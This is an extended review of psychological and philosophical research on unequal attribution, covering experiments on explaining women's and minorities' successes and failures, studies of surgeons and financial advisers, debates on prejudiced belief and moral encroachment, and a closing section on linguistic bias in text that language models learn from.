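Power could produce unequal attributions without giving anyone a motive to make them. For example, the observer who didn't know about group B's obstacles underestimated its members' skill. If a more powerful group created those obstacles, power caused the low expectation and the unequal attributions that followed. The observer had no wish to defend anything and would probably welcome a correction.

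Jost and Banaji's original position was close to this. In 1994 they argued that people attribute traits to groups through "information processing in an ideological environment" rather than because of individual motivations. By 2019 the motive to defend the system had become the theory's first principle, and Jost acknowledges that researchers did not test it directly until several years after the original article. The early version is compatible with the expectation account because it explains where stereotype expectations come from. The later version competes with that account because it implies that people who want to believe a hierarchy is fair will resist evidence that it isn't.

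Comparing societies can suggest whether power affects how people explain behaviour. Michael Bond and his colleagues asked men and women in Hong Kong and the United States to judge explanations of behaviour typical of each sex. Both sexes in Hong Kong preferred explanations that flattered men, but women in the United States, where the women's movement had challenged men's status, preferred explanations that flattered women. This fits the idea that people stop accepting an explanation once they question the hierarchy behind it. However, the two societies differ in many other ways, and Finchilescu thinks the statistical support was inadequate.

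Finchilescu measured whether Black and white adults in Durban under apartheid thought the racial and gender hierarchies were legitimate. Their opinions affected how they explained inequality between the groups and how they assigned blame for crimes, but generally not how they explained the actions, successes and failures of individuals. Finchilescu suggests that participants may not have thought of these individuals as group members, or may have seen them as untypical.

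This finding limits how much the power view can explain, because unequal attribution concerns how people judge individuals. Someone who thinks men's advantages are fair may well say that women rarely win mathematics competitions because they lack the talent. But that opinion may be a much weaker guide to how the same person will explain one particular woman's win.

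## Whether people show the pattern

All four explanations assume that unequal attribution happens. The evidence for this is patchier than one might expect, given the long argument over its causes. Many of the experiments date from the 1970s and 1980s, and most cover only how people explain success.

### When the answers must add up to 100%

Some of the evidence is weak because of how researchers collected it. They often asked people to divide the credit for a result among several causes, for example by cutting a circle into slices for ability, effort, the task and luck. People therefore couldn't give more credit to one cause without giving less to another.

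Suppose an observer thinks that the man and the woman who won the mathematics competition are equally talented, but that she worked harder. The table shows invented ratings of talent and effort as causes, then the same ratings as shares of a circle.

| Cause | Man, rating | Woman, rating | Man, share | Woman, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 6 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| Effort | 2 | 4 | 20% | 33% |
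| Easy problems | 1 | 1 | 10% | 8% |
| Luck | 1 | 1 | 10% | 8% |

The ratings differ only on effort, but the woman also seems to get less credit for ability in the shares. A researcher who saw only the shares might report that people think successful women are less talented, though this observer doesn't think so.

In *He's skilled, she's lucky*, Swim and Sanna found that this problem affected the strength of the gender differences for every cause except effort, where the results held up for both successes and failures. The title's contrast between his skill and her luck is therefore one of the less secure parts of the evidence. Deaux and Emswiller's luck-to-ability scale had the same weakness.

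### Women's successes

Hamilton and Lordan reviewed 16 papers on success published between 1974 and 2009. They counted how many studies found a difference, rather than pooling the sizes of the differences. They concluded that only two of the 12 studies of gender showed observers attributing women's successes to luck more than men's.

Even those two found it only in some conditions. In 1989, Almeida and Kanekar reported asking 336 students in India about men and women who worked as bank managers or personal assistants. The students thought female bank managers were luckier than male ones (3.41 against 2.48), but thought male personal assistants were luckier than female ones (3.10 against 2.26). The expectation account predicts this, because the students saw more luck when someone had succeeded in a job they associated with the other sex. The result is poor evidence of a general habit of denying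 women credit.

In the other study, by Reid, Kleiman and Travis, 180 students judged applicants for teaching jobs. Only the male students treated men and women differently. They attributed women's past successes more to luck when the job was teaching English and more to effort when it was teaching mathematics. The expectation account doesn't easily explain the English result, since the researchers had chosen English as the feminine subject.

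Hamilton and Lordan's count also makes the evidence against the pattern look stronger than it is, because two of the 12 studies could not have found a difference. In one, participants judged only women. In the other, Heilman and Guzzo told 29 students why each employee had succeeded and asked which rewards would be appropriate. Of the remaining ten studies, two found the pattern.

The count for ability has the opposite problem. Hamilton and Lordan list six gender studies with an effect on ability, but one is the study in which participants judged only women. Another found that people attributed success to ability less in nursing than in engineering or law, whether the student was a man or a woman. A third found that observers gave women more credit for ability than they gave men.

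This third study, which Jabes published in 1980, is the clearest reversal in the review. Female managers read letters of recommendation and personnel files for "David" or "Joan", whose careers were otherwise equivalent. They attributed Joan's success more to ability and David's more to luck, though the luck difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two differences may also be one, because the managers answered by dividing a circle, so a larger share for one cause left less for the others. (Hamilton and Lordan give the number of managers as 114 in one place and 144 in another, and the statistics they quote fit 144.) Favouritism towards their own group could explain the result, but Jabes did not ask any male managers for comparison.

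The two most recent gender studies in the review, from 1997 and 2009, found no difference in how people explained men's and women's successes. In the 2009 study, Sieverding and Koch showed 206 students a video of a man or a woman solving a difficult computer problem under time pressure, and told them the person had performed well above average. The students were no more likely to attribute the woman's success to luck than the man's.

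Hamilton and Lordan suggest that attitudes may have become more equal, or that people may have learned to hide unequal ones. The second possibility is hard to test by asking people directly. In 2021, Disher and colleagues found that Americans were more inclined to attribute women's knowledge to luck, which suggests that the older pattern hasn't disappeared entirely.

Research on how people rate men's and women's work also shows little sign of a large general bias. In 1968, Philip Goldberg found that women rated an article more favourably when its author was named as "John T. McKay" rather than "Joan T. McKay". *Joan McKay Versus John McKay* (1989) pools later experiments of this kind and reports a negligible average difference. However, these experiments measured how good people thought the work was, and someone could give Joan and John the same mark while still thinking that Joan had needed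 more help.

### Women's failures

Economists have recently run experiments on how people explain failure, paying them for accurate judgements. In *Do women receive less blame than men?*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2023) put 350 people, mostly students, into groups of three. One member of each group, the leader, chose between two investments. The expensive one had a 75% chance of success and the cheap one had a 25% chance. The leader alone paid the cost, but everyone in the group received the same return, so the cheap investment was the selfish choice.

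The other two members acted as evaluators. They heard the leader say "here", which revealed whether the leader was a man or a woman, but they never learned which investment the leader had chosen. They estimated the chance that the leader had chosen the expensive one, first without knowing the result, then given a success and given a failure.

The evaluators judged men and women alike after a success but blamed men more after a failure. Erkal and colleagues estimate that after a failure, an evaluator who started at 50% would fall to about 20% for a male leader and 28% for a female leader, whereas Bayes' rule gives 25% for both. The difference came from male evaluators, as female evaluators treated men's and women's failures almost identically.

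For failures, this is the opposite of unequal attribution. A stereotype of women as more generous might explain it, as a stereotype of women as helpful may have influenced Keck and Babcock's participants. But the evaluators did not expect women to be more generous before they learned the result, so if the stereotype mattered, it affected how they interpreted the failure.

The reversal may not be reliable, however. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2026), in *Gender Criteria Gap in Evaluation*, used the same investments with 591 people in 2019 and 2025. The main change was that evaluators could also reward or penalise the leader. This time the evaluators explained men's and women's results alike, for both successes and failures. With the same kinds of exclusion as in the earlier experiment, an evaluator's estimate that started at 50% would have fallen to about 24% after a failure by either a man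 or a woman.

Together, the two experiments give no good evidence that people blame women more than men when things go wrong. But participants judged whether a leader had been selfish or unlucky, and gender stereotypes about selfishness may differ from those about ability. Someone who gives a woman the benefit of the doubt about her motives may not do the same when she fails a mathematics test.

### Race

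The evidence on race looks more promising for the claim. Hamilton and Lordan conclude that in five of seven studies, observers attributed Black people's successes to luck more than they did white people's. The strongest is a 1981 study by Christopher Orpen, who asked 136 white managers in South Africa to explain other managers' performance. The records he gave them included those of a Black manager and a white manager with equally good results.

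| Cause of the success | Black manager | White manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4.86 | 6.10 |
| Effort | 5.02 | 6.04 |
| Easy task | 8.10 | 4.87 |
| Luck | 8.08 | 5.51 |

The four ratings total about 26 for the Black manager and 22.5 for the white one, so Orpen evidently did not make participants divide a fixed amount of credit. For equally poor results, participants gave more weight to internal causes when the manager was Black. The study therefore found unequal attribution for both success and failure. However, the participants were white managers living under apartheid, so it is hard to say how far the result applies elsewhere.

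Yarkin, Town and Wallston found a similar pattern for success in the United States in 1982. They gave 120 students a description of a highly successful 27-year-old banker, who was a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. The students attributed the white man's success more to ability, and less to effort or luck, than the success of any of the other three. Male and female students gave similar answers.

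The white man seems to have had an advantage over everyone else, rather than women and Black people having separate disadvantages that added up for Black women. A study that compared only Black men with Black women might have found no gender difference. Hamilton and Lordan report in their table that Yarkin and colleagues found no effect of gender on attributions to luck, but they describe a large effect in their text.

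In a study published in 1993, Greenhaus and Parasuraman compared Black and white managers in American banking, communications and electronics companies. They matched the managers by age, seniority, job and time at the company, then asked supervisors to explain how well each had done. The supervisors gave Black managers slightly less credit for ability (4.10 against 4.24 on a five-point scale) and for effort, and thought they had received more support.

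The gap in credit for ability was not significant among managers with more than a year's experience. This fits the expectation account, since supervisors had seen more of these managers' work. Hamilton and Lordan point out that it could also be because supervisors keep the people they like for longer. The study's gender result is unusable as they report it, because they say that supervisors gave highly successful women less credit for ability than men but print averages of 3.97 for women and 3.90 for men.

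The rest of the support is weaker. In a 1979 experiment by Greenberg and Rosenfield, white students who scored high on ethnocentrism (a preference for one's own ethnic group) gave Black people less credit for ability than white people who had done equally well on a test. Students who scored low gave Black people more credit. Whitehead and his colleagues found that white participants explained academic success the same way for both races. The review also counts a study by Knight and colleagues that did not ask about luck directly. Hamilton and Lordan inferred attributions to luck from how white students rated Black and white leaders and subordinates.

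The most recent of the seven studies, published by Ellis, Ilgen and Hollenbeck in 2006, found the reverse of both halves of the pattern. Groups of four people, one of them the leader, judged how dangerous simulated aircraft were. If the leader was Black, members of successful groups attributed the result more to ability and less to luck, and members of unsuccessful groups attributed it more to luck. Ellis and colleagues suggest that white participants felt guilty about racial inequality and were trying to compensate for it. They proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

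Hamilton and Lordan's total of 4,182 participants should not make readers much more confident. They count 1,628 people for Greenhaus and Parasuraman's study, but describe it as covering 748 managers. They count 364 for Whitehead's study, but say that 120 participants judged 364 people. Three-quarters of the papers come from America, and the race studies compare only Black people with white people.

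Research in schools covers other minorities and provides more evidence about failure. Glock, Shevchuk and Kleen (2022), in *Why Is Murat's Achievement So Low?*, summarise earlier studies of how teachers explain their pupils' results. Teachers tended to attribute ethnic minority pupils' successes more to effort and to outside causes, such as their own teaching. They attributed these pupils' failures mainly to internal and mostly stable causes. This is close to the full pattern of unequal attribution, but the American experiment that UTSA described found the reverse for success.

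In their own study, Glock and colleagues asked 73 trainee teachers in Germany to explain the poor results of Murat, a boy from an ethnic minority. The trainees' explanations were related to how they judged him. Those who preferred internal, stable causes thought his German was worse, while those who preferred external, stable ones, such as a lack of support from his parents, thought he was more intelligent. But every trainee read about the same boy, so we can't tell whether they would have explained a majority pupil's failure differently.

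### Surgeons and financial advisers

People can also explain two groups' results in the same way but treat the groups unequally, which a study of explanations alone would miss. In the 2026 experiment, evaluators could raise or lower the leader's pay by up to 100 units. When they were 50 percentage points more confident that a man had chosen the generous investment, they paid him about 19 units more. For a woman, the same increase in confidence added only about 6 units, which was not significantly different from zero. Erkal and colleagues conclude that evaluators rewarded men for both good intentions and good results, but women only for results.

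Records of decisions in real jobs have the opposite limitation, since they show what people did but not how they explained it. Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, used records from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, to see whether doctors kept sending patients to a surgeon after an unusually bad or good result. A bad result was a patient's death within a week of surgery, and a good one was the recovery of a patient who had been very likely to die.

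Sarsons matched male and female surgeons who had performed the same or very similar operations on similar patients and had been getting similar numbers of referrals from the referring doctor. The figures below show the average change in referrals per quarter from the quarter before the operation.

| Result of the operation | Male surgeon | Female surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| The patient died | +0.10 | −0.22 |
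| The patient recovered unexpectedly | +0.60 | +0.35 |

Referrals to male surgeons rose slightly even after a patient died, because their working relationships with the referring doctors were new and growing. But after a death, men received about 0.2 fewer referrals per quarter than similar surgeons whose patients survived, and women received about 0.6 fewer. The gap narrowed as doctors got to know a surgeon, but a woman needed about 22 successful operations in the previous year to close it. The referring doctor's own gender made no significant difference.

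Sarsons checked several other explanations. Other doctors kept sending patients to the women, so the women had not stopped accepting them. Deaths also did not predict further deaths more strongly for women than for men. Men might have received patients who were riskier in ways the records did not show, but the hidden difference would have had to be very large to explain the gap.

Low expectations of women alone would not produce this pattern. In the first Bayesian example, the observer's opinion of the group B competitor rose more after a win than the opinion of the group A competitor did, and it would also have fallen less after a loss (by 31 points against 45). The doctors' referrals to women instead rose less after good outcomes and fell more after bad ones than their referrals to men. Sarsons concludes that the doctors could have been following Bayes' rule only if their beliefs about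 surgeons' abilities differed from the surgeons' actual records, which were very similar for men and women.

Sarsons prefers the explanation that doctors attribute a surprising result to skill or to chance depending on their stereotypes. That would be unequal attribution in both halves of the pattern, in decisions that affect people's careers. But nobody asked the doctors why they thought the patients had died or recovered, so this explanation is inferred from their behaviour.

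The doctors also seem to have treated one woman's failure as information about other women. After a female surgeon's patient died, the share of the doctor's new referrals going to other women in that specialty fell by about half. A death under a male surgeon had no such effect on referrals to other men. This could be because women were only 17% of the surgeons, so a doctor would learn more about women in general from one woman's results than about men from one man's. If so, a good result should have helped other women, but Sarsons found no clear evidence that it did.

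Evidence from finance concerns only failure. In *When Harry Fired Sally*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2022) studied what happened to American financial advisers after an incident of misconduct. Women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs and 30% less likely to find new ones. Differences in productivity, type of misconduct or rates of reoffending did not explain this. An earlier version of the paper reports that women's misconduct was 20% less costly and that women were much less likely to repeat it.

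Managers may have attributed men's misconduct to circumstances and women's to character, or they may have blamed both in the same way but forgiven the men. The gap was smaller in firms with more women among their managers and executives, and Egan and colleagues found a similar pattern for men from ethnic minorities. They think managers are more forgiving of people from their own group. If so, women and minority men fare worse in finance largely because fewer managers share their gender or ethnicity.

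## Whether a socially caused judgement can also be an error

Even if a stereotype explains why doctors sent fewer patients to a female surgeon after a death, the doctors could still have been making a mistake. Similarly, a child who gets a sum wrong because a teacher taught the class a faulty method still has the wrong answer. Calling attributional bias social "rather than" an error treats what caused a judgement and whether it is wrong as alternatives, but a judgement can have a social cause and also be wrong. The claim is more plausible if "error" means something narrower than a wrong answer.

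### Three ways of being wrong about luck

An observer says "she was lucky" about the woman who won the mathematics competition. The remark is a sound inference if it follows from what the observer believes and has seen, and a reasoning error if it doesn't. It is true if she won because of luck. It is fair if the observer would have said the same about a man who won in the same way, knowing as much about him. The four invented observers below all make this remark.

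| The observer | Why she won | Sound? | True? | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up hearing that women can't do mathematics and has never met evidence against it | Skill | yes | no | no |
| Resents successful women and ignores her excellent record | Her favourite topic came up | no | yes | no |
| Calls every winner lucky without looking at the evidence | Skill | no | no | yes |
| Knows that she happened to read about the hardest problem the day before | She had seen the problem | yes | yes | yes |

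Fairness here means only equal treatment. Someone who thinks all winners deserve accurate credit would say the observer who calls everybody lucky is unfair to everybody with skill. An observer whose low expectations of women are accurate can also reason soundly and be right about this winner, yet say something he wouldn't have said about a man.

People don't always notice when these standards conflict. Cao et al. (2018) found that participants objected when someone else judged a man and a woman unequally, but then made the same judgement themselves, roughly in line with Bayes' rule.

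### Sound reasoning in bad surroundings

The philosopher Endre Begby defends people like the observer who grew up hearing that women can't do mathematics. In *Prejudice* (2021), he argues that a prejudiced belief can be false and still justified, meaning that the believer's evidence supports it well enough. Scientists of the past often had good evidence for theories that turned out to be wrong. In his summary of the book, *Prejudiced Belief* (Cardiff University, 2021), Begby points out that families and schools often spread prejudice. What they tell a child is evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, because children have to rely on other people for most of what they know.

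In a review of Begby's book *Prejudice*, McKenna describes Begby's example of a boy called Jonny. Most of the students in Jonny's mathematics class are boys, and his teachers often tell him that boys are better at the subject. Begby thinks Jonny may be justified in believing them. Jonny may also be justified in keeping the belief when he meets a girl who is good at mathematics, because everyone interprets new evidence in the light of what they already think. His teachers may also have warned him that some people will deny the difference and that he shouldn't trust them. Begby calls this "evidential preemption", because the warning gives Jonny a reason to discount their denials before he hears them.

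The make-up of the class is the weak part of Jonny's evidence. If most of his classmates had brown hair, he wouldn't conclude that brown-haired people are better at mathematics. Nobody can follow up every pattern they come across, and a child who generalised from every small group would form many false beliefs. It seems at least permissible for Jonny to ignore the make-up of his class, though what his teachers say is harder to dismiss.

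McKenna worries that Begby describes when prejudiced beliefs would be justified without showing how often real ones are. He also thinks that more matters than whether a belief fits the believer's evidence. In a society that has forgotten a genocide it committed, people's false beliefs about the past may fit everything they have read, but something is still wrong with those beliefs and with the people whose situation leads them to get their own history wrong.

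Begby doesn't want his argument to excuse discrimination. He holds that blame depends on what someone was in a position to know, but the duty to put a wrong right does not. If a selection committee turned a good candidate away because they sincerely believed what everyone had told them about women, they may not deserve blame, but they may still owe her a place. On this view, she can show that they discriminated against her without showing that they reasoned badly.

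### True statistics, wrongly extended

Jonny's belief about boys and girls is false, or at least far too simple. But some generalisations about groups are accurate, and it is less obvious what could be wrong with believing them. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, answers that a statistic can be accurate without being "projectable", or safe to extend to new cases. People who believe a statistic also make assumptions, often without noticing, about the circumstances in which it would continue to hold, and those assumptions can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate.

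The Hear This Idea interview *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* gives an example of a correct statistic leading to bad advice. Suppose most Dalmatians in Britain are infertile because their owners had them spayed. Someone who knows that most are infertile tells a friend not to bother having her Dalmatian spayed, since the dog probably can't have puppies anyway.

If girls in a town score lower than boys in mathematics because the girls' school has no mathematics teacher, an observer who knows the scores could reasonably predict a low mark for another girl at that school. The observer would be wrong to expect the same of a girl who has just moved to the town, or to say that a local girl who won a mathematics competition must have been lucky because girls have less talent. Refusing to extend a statistic to new circumstances can also be a mistake. Old people may sprint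 slowly partly because nobody expects them to run fast, but they would still be slower than young people if expectations changed.

Munton's argument is compatible with Begby's. An observer who has never heard about the missing teacher may have no reason to suspect that the scores are misleading. This observer is wrong about why the girls do badly but hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. Someone who has been told about the teacher no longer has that excuse. In *Lost in (Modal) Space*, Munton (2023) goes further and argues that matching our beliefs to the evidence can help us know how things are while making it harder to learn how they could be. She thinks this sometimes makes it rational to disregard a true figure about a group.

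### Causes that belong to a position

The missing teacher is an external cause in Weiner's scheme, along with hard problems and bad luck. This classification is correct but leaves out why the cause affects girls and not boys. The philosopher Sally Haslanger's account of explanation includes this. In *Social Explanation and Social Structure* (2012), she distinguishes an office from the person who holds it, such as the presidency from Barack Obama. A structural explanation accounts for what happens to people by the positions they occupy and how those positions relate to one another.

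One of her examples is Mary, a student whose teacher grades on a curve. If only the best tenth of the class can get an A, the quality of Mary's essay doesn't by itself explain her A, because the same essay would have earned a B in a stronger class. Another example is the Galton board, in which balls drop through rows of pins. Where one ball lands depends on chance, but the arrangement of the pins explains why most land near the middle. Similarly, the explanation of one woman's defeat in a competition may differ from the explanation of why women lose more often than men.

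Suppose the competition's training sessions are in the evening, when families in the town expect daughters but not sons to look after the younger children. A talented woman misses most of the sessions and loses. It is true that she didn't train enough, and in Weiner's scheme this is an internal cause she could control, so it invites blame. The problems were also hard, but they were equally hard for the men. Both explanations leave out the fact that anyone in her position at home would have missed the sessions.

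Adding "family duties" to a questionnaire as an external cause would help, but an observer who chose it might mean only that her parents were disorganised. To find out whether observers see a structural cause, a researcher would have to ask them whether a man with the same duties would have done any better.

### Whether the moral stakes change what one may believe

Someone who knows all this may still have statistical evidence that supports a stereotype. Brinkerhoff (2025), in *Sexist Beliefs in a Sexist World*, describes a teacher, Stacy, who meets two new pupils, Jenna and Joel. Stacy knows that girls score lower than boys on average in standardised mathematics exams, and she concludes that Jenna probably scored lower than Joel last year. Brinkerhoff supposes there is a nine in ten chance that a randomly chosen girl scored lower than a randomly chosen boy. Stacy's belief seems sexist, even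 though most people would believe a weather forecast with those odds.

Real differences between averages rarely justify so much confidence. According to the write-up of Munton's interview, men outperform women on spatial tests by about half a standard deviation. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen man will outscore a randomly chosen woman about 64% of the time. For that to happen nine times out of ten, the gap would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations. Someone who knew the actual gap and was still as confident as Stacy would be making an ordinary reasoning error.

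Where the evidence really is that strong, philosophers disagree about what Stacy may believe. Basu (2019), in *Radical moral encroachment*, argues that the amount of evidence a belief needs depends partly on the moral stakes. If 80% confidence is normally enough, a belief that could demean somebody might need 99%. Evidence as strong as Stacy's would then justify believing that it will rain, but not that Jenna did worse than Joel. Brinkerhoff explains that the history that produced the evidence also makes the stakes high. Sexism lowered girls' scores and made it more harmful to assume that a particular girl is bad at mathematics.

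Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, also argues that people can wrong others by what they believe about them, not only by what they do. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, distinguishes this from moral encroachment, the view that morality affects how much evidence is enough. If beliefs alone can wrong people, a friend who privately thinks "she was lucky" may be unfair to the winner while making no error of reasoning. If moral encroachment is right, the unfairness can make the reasoning itself inadequate, so the standards of inference and fairness are not separate.

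Evidentialists, whom Brinkerhoff calls purists, reply that only evidence bears on whether a belief is rational. McKenna reports Begby's objection that raising the standard of evidence doesn't remove the conflict, because someone in bad enough surroundings could have enough misleading evidence to meet it. Defenders of moral encroachment can answer that their rule is about what someone accepts as settled, not how confident they should be. The Bayesian observer described earlier put the probability that skill had decided a win at 0.58 for one group and 0.44 for the other. Rounding these to "he was skilled" and "she was lucky" turns a modest difference into opposite verdicts, and it seems reasonable to demand more evidence before doing so when someone's reputation is at stake.

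Brinkerhoff also offers the purists another way to take the history into account. On this proposal, Stacy may believe that Jenna probably scored lower, but she should also believe that sexism is the reason girls score lower. A true belief without its context can lead people to a false one. Brinkerhoff's example is a newspaper headline that said Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, spent a quarter of his time on "personal days". The figure was right, but most of those days were weekends and public holidays, and the average Canadian takes 34% of days off.

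Brinkerhoff doesn't choose between the two positions, but the purist proposal has an advantage for attributions. Stacy's belief about Jenna's score is a prediction, whereas an attribution is a belief about why something happened. A teacher goes beyond the evidence if they attribute Jenna's low mark to a lack of talent on the basis of an average that has other explanations. One can criticise that teacher without deciding whether morality affects what it is rational to believe.

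### Bias that people can't do without

Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, uses "bias" in a neutral sense, to mean any tendency, and argues that people need biases to know anything about the world. For example, many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light in the eye, so the visual system has to make assumptions about which is likely.

Those assumptions can come from a person's surroundings. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. According to Hear This Idea, Europeans and Americans are much more susceptible to it than Kalahari hunter-gatherers, perhaps because they grow up among right-angled buildings and learn to read such shapes as signs of depth. If so, the illusion has a social cause and the visual system is working as it should, but the judgement that the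 lines differ in length is still wrong.

Gabbrielle Johnson also studies what good and bad biases have in common. Her dissertation, *Cognition and the Structure of Bias*, describes three evaluators who each reject a woman called Mary from a graduate programme in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O believes in equality but somehow finds Mary less suitable. Hal is a computer program trained on records of which earlier students did well. Johnson thinks a bias can lie in how an evaluator gets from information to a conclusion, even if the evaluator has no beliefs about women.

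Mr. T's rejection may follow most naturally from his beliefs. If he has reasoned badly, he probably did so earlier, when he decided what women are like. Ms. O has no such belief about women, and her verdict conflicts with the beliefs she does hold. She is therefore the clearer case of a reasoning error in judging Mary, although a researcher who asked both of them about women's abilities might conclude that only Mr. T was biased.

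According to a review titled *Bias*, Thomas Kelly's 2022 book defines a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A referee who favours one team departs from a norm of impartiality, and calling the referee biased is a criticism. People can also use the word without criticism, as when they call a coin biased because it departs from the standard that fair coins set. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, disputes that the word has this uncritical sense.

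Under Kelly's definition of bias, the contrast in "social norms rather than errors" seems confused. The norms that matter for criticism are genuine ones, such as impartiality, not whatever a society happens to approve of. By following the social norm of internality, a teacher can systematically blame pupils too much. The definition also distinguishes bias from being wrong in a particular case. An observer who always attributes women's wins to luck is biased even when one of the women was lucky, while an observer who wrongly does so once may not be biased.

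### What a belief's origin can show

A belief produced by power can still be true. People who think that power shapes attributions sometimes infer that a belief is false because power produced it, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. As Amia Srinivasan notes in *The Archimedean Urge*, everyone believes what they do because of accidents such as where they were born and how they were educated. If that made beliefs false, all beliefs would be false, including the belief that power shapes attributions.

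The origin of a belief matters most when there is little other evidence to judge it by. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) contrasts such beliefs with a mathematical claim, where it makes no difference how someone came to believe it if they have the proof. It also warns that the account of the origin has to be true. Freud traced belief in God to a prehistoric horde of sons who killed their father, but few scientists take this seriously, so it gives nobody a reason to doubt that God exists.

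A good debunking argument therefore needs the further premise that power would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and that the believer has no good independent evidence for it. Suppose an observer is 50% confident that women are worse at mathematics, then hears a teacher say so. If teachers would say it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, then by Bayes' rule the observer's confidence should rise to 75%. If they would say it 90% of the time either way, the observer's confidence should stay at 50%. Hearing it from a hundred teachers who all learned it from the same textbook would add little evidence.

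Even then, it follows only that the observer should be less confident. *That is just what they want you to believe* (2018) defends an argument of this kind about the economic elite and concludes that "you should lower your confidence in your belief". The judgement may still be correct, since a woman may have been lucky even if her rivals had strong motives for calling her lucky.

The extra premise can hold for one belief and fail for a closely related one. The earlier observer counted group B's wins correctly but didn't know about the obstacles. If a more powerful group created those obstacles, power caused the observer's belief about the wins. But the observer wouldn't have formed that belief if it were false, so the argument doesn't undermine it. The argument does undermine the further belief that group B has less talent, because the observer would have formed that belief whether or not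 it was true.

Learning where a belief came from can also change whether it is reasonable to keep it. Jonny may have been justified in trusting his teachers. If he later finds out that they would have said the same thing whatever the facts, and his confidence doesn't change at all, he is reasoning badly.

A belief with social causes can still be badly reasoned, because society can give people motives and habits that lead them away from the evidence. Brinkerhoff describes a man who adopts the view that women are unfit for high office because he wants to fit in with a traditional community. In another example, a doctor who has absorbed a stereotype about hysterical women attributes a patient's chest pain to anxiety, though the doctor may not believe the stereotype. Brinkerhoff assumes from the start that sexist beliefs are irrational. Begby would dispute that assumption, but he accepts that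 many of them are.

### What is left of "rather than"

The modest claim that attributional bias is "not merely" a matter of errors still holds, because it is compatible with people having reasoned badly.

A particular judgement can be social rather than an error if "error" means unsound inference. Jonny might be an example. But showing that the judgement had a social cause isn't enough to establish this. We also need to know what the person believed and what evidence they had, which Morris and Larrick investigated with readers of the Castro essays. A soundly inferred judgement may still be false or unfair, so "social rather than an error" is incorrect if it means that nothing went wrong.

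A cause and a verdict can't be shares of the same total, so "more than faulty reasoning" needs a different reading. One could ask how much of the difference between groups would disappear if observers had correct information but reasoned as they do now. One could then compare that with how much would disappear if they kept their beliefs but reasoned soundly from them. Suppose an observer gives men 20 more points of credit than women. Correct information might reduce the gap by 15 points and sound reasoning by 10. These add up to more than 20 because part of the gap depends on both false beliefs and unsound reasoning, as when a false stereotype leads the observer to ignore good evidence.

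On this reading, whether the claim is true can depend on the setting. In the hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues, mistaken beliefs about average scores explained most of the apparent favouritism towards Indians, so information mattered more than reasoning there. We don't know whether this was also true of the doctors who stopped referring patients to female surgeons, because nobody measured what they believed about those surgeons before the patients died.

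## What language models trained on human text do

Language models learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, most of it written by people. If those people explained men's and women's successes differently, a model could reproduce the difference, although it has no career or social position to protect. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, which can weaken or reverse what it learned from the text.

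### How wording implies a cause

Writers can imply a cause without stating one. *Communication of stereotypes* (Schoel and Roessel, 2014) gives two possible remarks about a pupil in a German classroom: "Cem does not know the answer to the maths question" and "Cem is not well-educated". Both could describe the same moment, but only the second suggests that Cem will get the next question wrong too.

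Psychologists sort such remarks with the linguistic category model, which Gün Semin and Klaus Fiedler developed in the 1980s. It ranks descriptions from concrete to abstract. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of wording | What someone might write about a winner | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | "She answered the last question." | one visible act |
| Interpretive action verb | "She outclassed her rivals." | a kind of act |
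| State verb | "She loves mathematics." | a lasting state of mind |
| Adjective | "She is gifted." | a trait |

*Language use in intergroup contexts* (Maass, 1989) found that people described good behaviour by their own group and bad behaviour by another group more abstractly than the reverse, whether they chose from ready-made descriptions or wrote their own. Someone who reads enough of these descriptions could conclude that the writer's group is good by nature and only occasionally behaves badly.

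Later experiments suggested that the bias comes more from expectations than from loyalty to one's group. In Maass (1995), *Linguistic intergroup bias*, 151 northern and southern Italians described behaviour that either fitted or contradicted the stereotypes of the two regions. They used more abstract language for behaviour that fitted, whether it was good or bad. Schoel and Roessel found the same among German and Turkish teenagers, who favoured their own group only in some circumstances, such as when foreign pupils outnumbered German ones or conflict between the groups was frequent.

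This wording seems to convey how long a cause will last more than whether it lies in the person. Arcuri and Maass (1993), in *Linguistic Intergroup Bias and Implicit Attributions*, had people choose between two explanations of an event. One used interpretive action verbs, which make the person look responsible but suggest that the event may not recur, and the other used state verbs, which imply less responsibility but more permanence. People chose the action verbs for their own group's bad behaviour. In Weiner's terms, they protected their group by making the cause look less stable, even though this made it look more internal. A model that learned from such text might treat men's success as more likely to last without attributing it any more to the men themselves.

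### Looking for the pattern in real text

Most of this evidence comes from short descriptions in experiments. Beukeboom (2025) notes in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* that there is still little research on how people communicate stereotypes in their own words.

Sports commentary is a useful source because commentators spend hours explaining why players succeed or fail. In 1996 Rada reported that commentators on American football praised nonwhite players more for physical attributes and less for cognitive ones than they praised white players. A measure of locus (whether a cause is internal or external to the person) would miss this difference, because speed and intelligence are both internal.

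*Investigating Sports Commentator Bias within a Large Corpus of American Football Broadcasts* (2019) looked for differences of this kind by computer, matching the words around each mention of a player against lists of positive and negative terms. Commentators have reason to praise a quarterback, who decides where to throw the ball, for different qualities than a player who tackles. If Black and white players tend to play in different positions, that could explain a difference in praise. The researchers tried to compare players in the same position, but only quarterbacks had enough matching words.

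Shi and Morstatter (2026), in *Gender Attribution in Causal Beliefs*, collected about 18 million original English-language tweets from three days in 2022 and 2023. They used one language model to extract phrases that named a cause and its effect, and another to label the cause as male, female or neither. Tweets that named a woman as the cause were more often negative in tone, and tweets that named a man were slightly more often positive. People more often named women as causes of love, tears and anxiety, and men as causes of power, inflation and war.

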